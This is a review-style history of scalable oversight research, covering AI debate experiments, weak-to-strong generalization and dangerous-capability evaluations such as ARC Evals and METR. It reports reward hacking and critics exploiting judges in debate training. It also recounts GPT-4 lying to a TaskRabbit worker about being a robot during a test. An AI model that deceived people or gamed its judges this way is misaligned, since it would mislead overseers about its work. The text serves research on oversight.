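Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a big question. There are 168 primes below 1,000, but suppose Alice says 169. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to 169, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, and they repeat the process on it. After about ten rounds only one number is left, perhaps 721, which Alice has to call prime. She loses because the judge, who has only had to add a few numbers until now, can check that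 721 is 7 times 103. About 330 rounds would be enough for all the numbers of up to 100 digits, though nobody could count the primes among them one by one.

The analogy assumes that Bob always knows which half is wrong, however much computation that takes. Real debaters have limited computing power, and this assumption later caused the most serious problem for debate.

### The MNIST experiment

Irving and colleagues tried debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small network that could see only a few pixels of each image. Two debaters who saw the whole image took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They could not lie about a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading pixels.

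| How the judge decided | 6 pixels | 4 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| From random pixels, without a debate | 59.4% | 48.2% |
| After a debate in which the liar could change its claim | 74.4% | 59.7% |
| After a debate in which the liar first committed to a digit | 88.9% | 85.2% |

The percentages are the judge's accuracy. Making the liar commit to one answer helped a great deal, because a lie that can change to fit each new pixel is much harder to refute. Many of the successful lies were claims that a 5 was an 8 or a 4 was a 9. Debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so an honest debater couldn't show that part of an 8 was missing, which is probably why these lies worked.

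The debaters were search programs that tried out moves on the judge itself, so the experiment didn't show that trained systems would learn to be honest. It also couldn't show how people would respond to misleading arguments in ordinary language. Irving and colleagues named belief bias, people's tendency to accept arguments for what they already believe, as one reason debate might fail.

### People in place of models

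No AI system in 2018 could hold a serious debate in ordinary language. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) proposed using people as debaters as well as judges, since the main uncertainty was about human judgment. Such an experiment needs no machine learning, but the researchers must know the right answer, the wrong one must sound plausible to the judge, and cues such as tone of voice should not reveal who is lying.

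Irving and Askell's own trials showed how easily a debate can go wrong. In an informal game, two people argued over whether a hidden picture showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. The honest player usually won, but a judge could spoil the game by asking both players to list details quickly, since people are slow at inventing lies. In a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge picked the liar after misunderstanding the question, and the honest debater never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell then let the judge ask questions. OpenAI also began hiring full-time social scientists, according to its announcement of the paper.

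Meanwhile, Ought, a small research organization, was testing the assumption behind amplification. Ought (2018) used the term "factored cognition" for answering a hard question by splitting it among people who each see only a small part. Ought's founder, Andreas Stuhlmüller, said the first trials were small and used people who already knew the research. By late 2019, more than 60 participants were working a combined total of over 150 hours a week on Ought's experiments.

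The most detailed published experiment, Ought (2020), used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a review, made a true or false claim about it, and built a short argument from subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each participant then judged one step without seeing the review or the other steps. Ought counted a claim as true only if the combined judgments supported every step.

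Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments. Participants who saw only the claim could do no better than guess. The method classified 65% of the claims correctly with one layer of quotations, and 69% when subclaims were added. These figures were optimistic, because Ought had chosen the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under other rules, accuracy with subclaims ranged from 55% to 67%. The participants disagreed too much for the result to be stable.

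One failure involved a film review that people could see only a small part of. The false claim was that the film was about high-school activists, and the supporting quotations included the reviewer's descriptions of them as "rich kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the clues were scattered through the review, and the person arguing against the claim couldn't show this with the short quotations allowed. Ought thought that larger arguments and written explanations would help, but it hadn't tested either.

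### OpenAI's debates about physics

OpenAI's team set a stricter standard. They wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time, reasoning that if honesty has a real advantage, it should be obvious without statistics. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues held in the second half of 2019 about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. One puzzle is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts (it doesn't). Judges had up to ten minutes to read a debate.

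For the first debates, the team began with online crowd workers, then tried bright and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, but even these judges were unreliable. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from weak points. The team therefore divided debates into rounds, each about a single claim from the round before. But statements had to be very short, so dishonest debaters could later claim to have meant something else.

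The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know which claim the debate went on to examine, so a liar must decide every detail in advance or risk contradicting the copy. People can't be copied, but a team of two can serve the same purpose. The new rule seemed to work in practice, and in theory it let debate solve a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

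This was a research program in the sense used here, at least for the few people in it. They ran debates, found a way to cheat, changed the rules and tried again, basing each version on what the last one had revealed. This continued until they found a way to cheat that they could not prevent.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (December 2020) that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal mistake that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false but couldn't tell the judge which step was wrong.

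They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. The honest debater says the number isn't prime, gives the result of a standard test and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks some number *X* and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than *X*.
2. It has no prime factor larger than *X*, apart from itself.

Together the claims imply that the number is prime. At least one is false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing the factors. If the debaters split the range again, each narrower claim is almost certainly true, because very few of the ranges contain a factor. The liar can also make the same objection to an honest proof, insisting that it contains a mistake somewhere. In both cases the judge sees a long argument whose steps hold up when checked, and an opponent who says there is an error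 but can't find it.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that finding factors is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The physics puzzles worried them more. To defend a wrong answer, a debater could choose a subclaim that supported it, sounded like something an honest person would say, and had roughly an even chance of being true. The debater could then defend that subclaim in the same way, and so on. After ten subclaims, the chance that all of them were true would be about one in a thousand if they were independent, but nobody would know which were false.

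Judges couldn't reject arguments just for being long, because honest ones were long too. For some puzzles, writing out less than half of an honest argument took about 30 steps, and one error could ruin the argument. An expert may also be rightly sure of an answer from long experience but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can check.

Irving and others had warned years earlier that debate might fail when perfect play takes too much computation. The team now found that people could create such situations in ordinary language for every physics question it was studying. This suggested that judges could trust only arguments that were short enough to search for errors or that would still hold if they contained a few. Barnes and Christiano believed such arguments couldn't justify many important decisions. They thought the problem also limited amplification, which relies on large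 trees of subquestions too. Theorists later worked on debates that require less computation from the honest side, beginning with *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023).

### Why the work slowed

Ought also changed direction after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in June 2020, and built Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. Ought's *Elicit* describes a literature review divided into about ten subtasks, such as searching, summarizing and extracting details. Ought aimed to supervise each step of the reasoning instead of only the final result. About 1,500 people used Elicit each month by early 2022.

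Some of the original research continued in the product, and Ought planned to try debates about scientific claims there. But a useful literature search doesn't show whether people with little context can solve arbitrarily hard problems together. The forum writer Wei Dai later commented on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) to ask what had become of the experiments. He found them inconclusive and had seen no further results.

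Few researchers worked on scalable oversight. Christiano helped write the papers on comparisons, amplification and debate as well as the report on obfuscated arguments, and William Saunders worked on Ought's experiments and OpenAI's debates. By early 2021, Irving, Amodei and Christiano had all left OpenAI. Departures matter more in a group this small, although people may also leave a line of work because it has stalled.

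Scalable oversight experiments also took a lot of human work. An hour of comparisons was enough to teach a robot to do backflips, while Ought's far larger effort produced 49 usable arguments and an unstable result. Experts who can argue well for a wrong answer are hard to find. Failed debates were also hard to interpret, because the method, the question or the debater might have caused the failure.

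The weakness of early models probably explains more than either of these. The same few people at OpenAI developed preference learning and debate at almost the same time, so a shortage of researchers can't explain why only preference learning spread. Preference learning could start with Atari games and simulated robots, which were available in 2017. Debate and amplification needed systems that could reason in ordinary language, and without such systems the researchers had to pay people to take their place. Machine learning researchers elsewhere had little they could run and improve.

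But better models alone would not have removed the obfuscated arguments problem. Barnes and Christiano had no new debate rule to propose, but they suggested studying when to trust what a model has learned from data. They thought experiments on models or theoretical work would suit this better than more debates between people.

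## Scalable oversight since 2021, with real models and human judges

By 2021, GPT-3 could answer questions in ordinary language, but researchers had no agreed way to test whether people could supervise it. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test this in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), a post she wrote in her own name while working at Open Philanthropy.

Her main example was medical advice. GPT-3 had learned more about illness than most people know, but when someone described their symptoms, it tended to answer like a random internet user. People without that knowledge could not easily get the model's best advice, or tell whether they had got it.

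### Sandwiching

Cotra suggested choosing a task on which a model does better than one group of people and worse than another, so that the model is "sandwiched" between them. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then check the results. For example, people who can't program might supervise a model that writes code, or people with only a dictionary might supervise one that translates. The experts' judgments show how far a method of supervision falls short. This approach uses a real model, whereas Ought and OpenAI had paid people to act as one.

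Cotra also thought this work could employ many more people than theoretical research. Much of it was engineering, managing contractors and common sense, and she guessed that a good software engineer could retrain for it in 6 to 12 months. She conceded that the work didn't directly address the risk of a model that behaves well in training and turns against people later. One commenter doubted that oversight would be easy even without such a model, comparing it to a business owner who knows no law trying to get a good contract from a lawyer who doesn't know what the owner wants. The commenter argued that this problem still has no good solution after centuries of practice.

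Anthropic ran the first experiment of this kind. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested participants on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU has exam questions, up to professional level. QuALITY has questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. They could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter model.

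Five people worked on each task, answering 100 questions with the model and another 100 without it. The researchers dropped one person from each group for scoring too high without the model (84% and 89%), since the experiment required people who were worse at the task than the model.

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompt | 65.6% | 66.9% |
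| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Confidence-weighted vote of people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People and the model did better together than either did alone. Participants learned to distrust the model's arithmetic, to ask about each possible answer in a fresh conversation, and to request quotations they could look up in the story. But they also believed some false claims that the model made confidently. On the MMLU questions where their combined vote gave an answer 99% confidence, that answer was right only 81% of the time.

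Bowman and colleagues simplified Cotra's design. Participants couldn't retrain the model, an answer key replaced the experts, and participants saw the right answer after each question. The last change matters most, because people who supervise a system that knows more than they do won't find out whether they were right. Still, the experiment needed only a chat model, public questions and ten people, so other groups could easily run their own versions.

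### Debates about a story

QuALITY also became the usual test for debate. The first attempts used human debaters and came from New York University, where Samuel Bowman worked. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired writers to argue for right and wrong answers and support them with short quotations. Then 194 crowd workers answered the questions with 90 seconds' access to the story. The quotations made them more accurate, but the arguments had no clear effect.

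The arguments may have failed to help because the two writers had not responded to each other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added rebuttals and gave the judges five minutes, but the arguments still didn't help.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) made bigger changes. The judges never saw the story, only what the debaters chose to quote from it. Most debaters were on the university's debate team, and each debate lasted until the judge ended it. The researchers also introduced a comparison called consultancy, in which one expert argues for an answer that is wrong half the time while the judge asks questions. They intended it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model learns to sound right to people who can't tell whether it is right.

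Debate now did significantly better than consultancy. Dishonest consultants fooled the judges 40% of the time, often by holding back the decisive passage, which an opponent in a debate could have quoted. But when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate no longer did better than consultancy. GPT-4 debated poorly because it quoted too little, and its dishonest arguments as a consultant were so unconvincing that judges caught it 87% of the time.

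Better models and more careful prompting soon changed this. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had GPT-4 Turbo draft each argument 16 times and used the draft that another model rated most persuasive. Both human and model judges did much better with debate. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The debate result was encouraging because training a model to win debates would also make it more persuasive.

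| Study | Debaters | Judges | Judge's access to the story | No arguments | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Hired writers | People | Five minutes, plus quotations | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues | Skilled people | People | Debaters' quotations only | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | Debaters' quotations only | – | 80% | 78% |
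| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | Debaters' quotations only | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | Models | Debaters' quotations only | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The percentages show how often judges chose the right answer. In the first row, judges could also abstain, which they did about 7% of the time.

### Missing information or missing skill

In the successful experiments, the judges had never seen the story, so debate helped them partly by supplying quotations. Debate could help the judges in the two null results only through argument, because they already had the story and the best quotations, but its arguments didn't help. Khan and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters were stronger than the judges only in having the text. They added that without a tool for verifying quotations, a dishonest debater could invent a different story.

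A supervisor of advanced AI may instead lack the skill to judge its work. Someone can read every line of a proof or a program and still not know whether it is right. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tested whether debate helps such a supervisor, using nine tasks that included mathematics, logic and questions about images. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

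Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. It clearly beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and even then judges did best when they were given the article themselves. On text tasks with nothing hidden, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better after a debate than alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain, and Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse.

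Kenton and colleagues suspected that consultancy was too easy to beat because the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so they also studied cases where the model argued for its own answer. Judges found this consultant equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. With an opponent present, they were much better at noticing wrong answers and slightly worse at accepting right ones. That tradeoff is good for training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the result also matters for everyday use, since a person who asks one model a question and decides whether to accept the answer is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy.

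In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) propose an explanation for when debate can make up for a judge's lack of skill. One model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairs of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. In the three pairs where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what it said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis.

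People may be better than weak models at using debates. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on little-known technologies, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and nothing was hidden from the judges. The researchers recorded each person's initial belief and arranged for about half to start with a false one. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy made no significant difference. Judges had only two answers to choose from, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

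Debate had mixed results with model judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this drop could be due to chance. Khan and colleagues had also found that people were better judges than models. This is a problem for AI companies because training requires far more judgments than people can supply.

Human judges have their own weaknesses. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports that, in a small sample, people tended to judge more accurately when they relied on physical evidence described in the debate. This finding fits the QuALITY results, where the debates that helped gave judges evidence they could trust.

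### Weak-to-strong generalization

Debate is meant to improve the judge. In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the supervisor stays weak. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, they trained a strong model on a weaker model's answers, including the mistakes. The weak model stands for people, and the strong one for a future AI that knows more than people do. The strong model might copy the mistakes, or it might recognize the task from the answers and do it better than the weak model.

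The experiment has three steps.

1. A small model learns a task from correct answers and reaches accuracy $A_{\text{weak}}$.
2. The small model labels new examples, and a large model trains on those labels. The large model reaches $A_{\text{student}}$.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct answers and reaches $A_{\text{ceiling}}$, which shows what it can do with perfect supervision.

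The main measure is the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{A_{\text{student}}-A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{weak}}}.$$

If the small teacher model scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 15 of the 30 points between teacher and ceiling, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than its teacher, and 100% means it reached the ceiling despite the teacher's mistakes.

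GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks with a teacher at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the researchers encouraged it to stay confident where it disagreed with the teacher's labels. But it recovered far less when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task most like real alignment training.

Burns and colleagues warned that their setup might make the problem look too easy. GPT-4 had already been trained on a lot of human writing about these tasks, but a future model may need to learn things that no human has explained in writing. A very capable model may also be good at predicting human mistakes, which would make it more likely to learn them. Small models make different mistakes, which may be harder to imitate.

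The method spread quickly because it needs only two models of different sizes and a dataset with known answers. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites more than a dozen follow-up papers, on subjects from image models to mathematical explanations of why the student can outperform its teacher.

### The Superalignment team

Burns belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was five months old when the paper came out. OpenAI had announced the team in July 2023, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence, partly by building an AI that could do alignment research. It also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, which was more than any scalable oversight group had ever had.

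In November OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returned within days. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had become a lower priority than products. OpenAI dissolved the team that week, less than a year after announcing it. *Fortune* reported that the team had never received the promised 20%.

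Because the research program depended on one company, its four-year plan ended with the team, and no outsider could take over its computing budget or retrain GPT-4 as its members had. But Leike continued the research at Anthropic, papers the team had been working on still came out that summer, and academics were already extending weak-to-strong generalization with smaller models. Work on debate had nearly stopped when its main researchers left OpenAI a few years earlier, because few people elsewhere could continue it.

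### Common measures and a reply to obfuscated arguments

As more groups studied scalable oversight, researchers needed a way to compare methods. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery argued in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) that earlier experiments on debate did not carry over to other methods. They proposed measuring how much better an AI scores under a method when it argues for the truth than when it argues for a falsehood. This tests whether the method rewards honesty, which matters more for training than the judge's accuracy. They also released software for testing new methods the same way.

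In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels and colleagues studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. They had models of different strengths play four games, including debate and one in which a model hides a flaw in code, and gave each model a chess-style rating. They then calculated the chance that a chain of models, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, would keep control across a gap of 400 points, at which the weaker player in chess would win about one game in eleven. The chance was about 52% for debate and 9% to 14% for the other three games, and it fell further for stronger systems. These figures depend on simple games and on extrapolation, so they are better for comparing methods than for predicting whether oversight of a real system would fail.

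Theorists returned to the problem of obfuscated arguments, long arguments with a hidden mistake, which had stopped OpenAI's experiments in 2020. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving, by then at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras of Google DeepMind proposed prover-estimator debate to address this problem.

1. The prover makes a claim and splits it into smaller claims that would support it.
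2. The estimator says how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
3. The prover picks one of these estimates and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for a person to check.

The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, whereas an honest debater in the older versions had to find the false step. A liar who doesn't know where the mistake is can't reliably beat a sensible estimate, so hiding the mistake from everyone no longer helps. The proof requires an honest argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion. Some true claims may have no such argument, especially those that rest on a long chain of steps, each of which has to hold. OpenAI's physics debates had contained arguments with such chains.

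Buhl and colleagues at the institute also examined when a developer could rely on debate. In 2025 they sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The argument requires that the system has learned to debate well, that debating well makes it honest, that it stays honest after release, and that it is used only where occasional mistakes are tolerable. Experiments on judges bear mostly on the second requirement.

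### Training on debates

Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train models, but nearly all the experiments up to 2024 prompted models that were already trained. Training is a harder test because it rewards a model for exploiting the judge's mistakes. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. In debate, the model also learned to criticize its own solutions. If the judge accepted a solution in 6 of 8 votes, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

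Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, its accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak itself was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The same formula as in weak-to-strong generalization, with 72.6% as the starting point, gives

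$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}\approx 45\%.$$

The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because if nobody knows the right answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

But the critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited each critique to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to such judge hacking unless developers guard against it. In a similar experiment the same year, Wells and colleagues found that the solver's accuracy rose while the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues point out that the setups differed, since Wells's model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began.

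The designs of these experiments build on one another. Later groups adopted consultancy from Michael and colleagues. By 2024 Google DeepMind was also using a fairer version, in which the model argues for the answer it believes, and Elasky and colleagues made that version their main comparison. Google DeepMind researchers called for training experiments in their 2024 paper, and several of them later carried one out. In 2026 Voudouris and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that a diverse jury could protect debate against a judge's systematic errors, and Carro and colleagues tested juries within months. A confidence-weighted vote raised the accuracy of human groups from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no form of jury significantly helped the models. The work has also spread beyond OpenAI, where most of it took place until 2020. Carro's team is largely Argentine, and Elasky's team works outside the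 large AI companies.

The measurements have accumulated much less. Of the 2026 experiments, Carro's used 100 pairs of claims its team wrote, Elasky's used code and logic puzzles, and Google DeepMind's used a private set of mathematics problems. Each used different models and a different main measure of success. Elasky and colleagues declined to reconcile their results fully with earlier ones because the tasks, judges and rules differed too much. A new group can improve on an earlier design easily enough, but because of these differences it usually can't show that its debates work better than those from two years earlier.

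## Evaluations of dangerous capabilities

Oversight is hardest when a model can do more than its supervisor, so developers also need to know what their models can do. The field of dangerous capability evaluations formed faster than any other part of AI safety. In early 2022 almost nobody tested language models for abilities that could enable a catastrophe. By mid-2024 the British and American governments had institutes for this work, the leading AI companies had published safety policies that depended on the results, and anyone could download the British institute's testing software.

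A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping a novice make a biological weapon. Evaluators want to know the most a determined user could get a model to do, so they give it tools, try many prompts and often switch off its safeguards.

### ARC Evals and the test of GPT-4

In 2022, Beth Barnes, who had run OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles, started one of the first teams to test AI models for dangerous capabilities. The team, ARC Evals, belonged to the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI. It became independent in late 2023 and took the name METR, for Model Evaluation and Threat Research.

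Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals tested whether early versions of the model could acquire money and computing power, copy themselves to new machines and keep running without human help. The researchers had the model repeatedly write down its reasoning, choose an action and read the result. They gave it smaller tasks that this would require, such as setting up a language model on a new server or getting a person to do a simple job.

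In one test the model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and it contacted a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. The model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. Press reports often made the model sound more independent than it was. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for it.

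ARC Evals concluded that the versions of GPT-4 it tested could not replicate on their own. The group had no access to the final model and had not trained any version for these tasks, so the result was weak evidence about what GPT-4 might do with better tools. But outsiders had tested a company's model for catastrophic risks before its release and the company had published their findings, and both practices later became common.

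### From a list of dangers to a set of tasks

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane and colleagues, 2023) did for this field what "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had done for accidents. Its authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center and several universities. The paper defined extreme risks by scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It distinguished dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause such harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would.

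Shevlane and colleagues suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm in the hands of a malicious user, or if the model itself had harmful aims. Evaluators could therefore start with abilities, which are easier to test than intentions. The paper listed nine:

- cyber-offense
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- acquiring weapons
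- long-horizon planning
- building AI systems
- situational awareness, a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it
- self-proliferation, meaning escape and self-copying

The paper also explained that a developer could use the answers to decide whether to continue training, whether to release a model and how well to protect it from theft, and could report them to governments. Much of the paper's list is still in use. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a technical report on recent models, covers cyber offense, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication.

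The first published set of tasks for agents followed within months. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), Megan Kinniment and colleagues at ARC Evals built four simple agents from GPT-4 and Claude models and gave them 12 tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help. An easy one was to find a password in a computer's files, and a hard one was to prepare a phishing attack on a particular person. The agents completed only the easiest tasks and made some progress on others.

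Kinniment and colleagues warned that these failures gave little assurance about the next generation of models, and that further training might make even the existing ones much more competent. A list of passes and failures also had no scale, so it couldn't show whether the agents were one year or ten from completing the hard tasks.

### Why companies and governments needed the results

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to test for dangerous capabilities each time the effective computing power behind its models grew fourfold, and to pause if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards required for it were ready. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. METR had helped develop the idea of such policies, so evaluators helped create the demand for their own work.

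Governments began using evaluations of dangerous capabilities at almost the same time. In November 2023 the United Kingdom hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park and launched an AI Safety Institute there (since renamed the AI Security Institute, or UK AISI). The United States also announced one, and several other countries followed. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025), the institute has tested leading models since November 2023. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers tests of more than 30 of them in areas such as cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. Companies gave the institute access voluntarily, and laws requiring testing came later.

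This resembles the history of bioethics, in which a few people had prepared to give advice before commissions and courts wanted it. The evaluators had a further advantage because anyone with an internet connection could use a capable model, and ChatGPT had just made the subject urgent for politicians.

The new customers needed evaluators to say how much capability was dangerous, which proved difficult. In January 2024, OpenAI reported an experiment in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students worked on questions about creating a biological threat. Some had only the internet, and others also had GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant, and OpenAI said it was unclear how large an increase would be dangerous.

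By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind could no longer rule out that their models might help with chemical, biological or related misuse. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* describes how each company released a model with extra safeguards against such misuse. The evaluations had changed what the companies did, even though the companies had not proved that these models were dangerous.

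### Inspect and the call for a science of evaluations

In May 2024, UK AISI made Inspect, the software it uses for its own tests, free for anyone to use. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model attempts them, including its prompts and tools, and a "scorer" that marks the result. Because the parts are separate, a researcher can run another group's test on a new model, or change the tools and keep everything else the same. Inspect also records every step the model takes, so another group can check whether a success was real.

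METR had already built software for its tests, but it moved them to Inspect. UK AISI released more of the code behind its evaluations in June 2026, a month after it strengthened a partnership with its Australian counterpart to share findings and agree on good practice.

Shared software makes a test easier to repeat, but the test can still measure the wrong thing. Apollo Research, a London organization that tests models for deception, made this argument in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024), citing an experiment by Melanie Sclar and colleagues. They found that changing a prompt's formatting, such as its spacing and punctuation, shifted one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An evaluator who chose the wrong format would have badly underestimated that model.

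Apollo wanted evaluators to report statistical uncertainty and to establish what each test measures, how much of a model's possible behavior it covers and how far the result depends on details of the setup. It thought regulators would soon rely on evaluations in ways the field could not yet support. A model may fail a dangerous task only because the evaluator used a poor prompt or the wrong tools, so failure is weaker evidence about what the model can do than success is. Apollo's concerns therefore apply most strongly to failures, which companies would like to cite as evidence of safety.

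### How the time horizon works

METR addressed the missing scale with the time horizon, which Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues introduced in March 2025. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a skilled person. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of their paper, gives the example of speeding up a Python program with a graphics chip, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure.

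1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person needs 30 minutes and another 120, the task counts as 60 minutes long.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools that the people had. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
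3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length. With *t* for the time a person needs, *h* for the agent's 50% horizon and β for the steepness of the curve, it can be written as

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}.$$

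Fitting means choosing the *h* and β that best match the agent's record of successes and failures. Suppose the best fit is *h* = 60 minutes and β = 0.6.

| Time a person needs | Predicted chance that the agent succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

The agent's 50% horizon is one hour. On the same curve, its 80% horizon is about 12 minutes, so requiring more reliability makes the horizon much shorter. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and the same β would have a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task.

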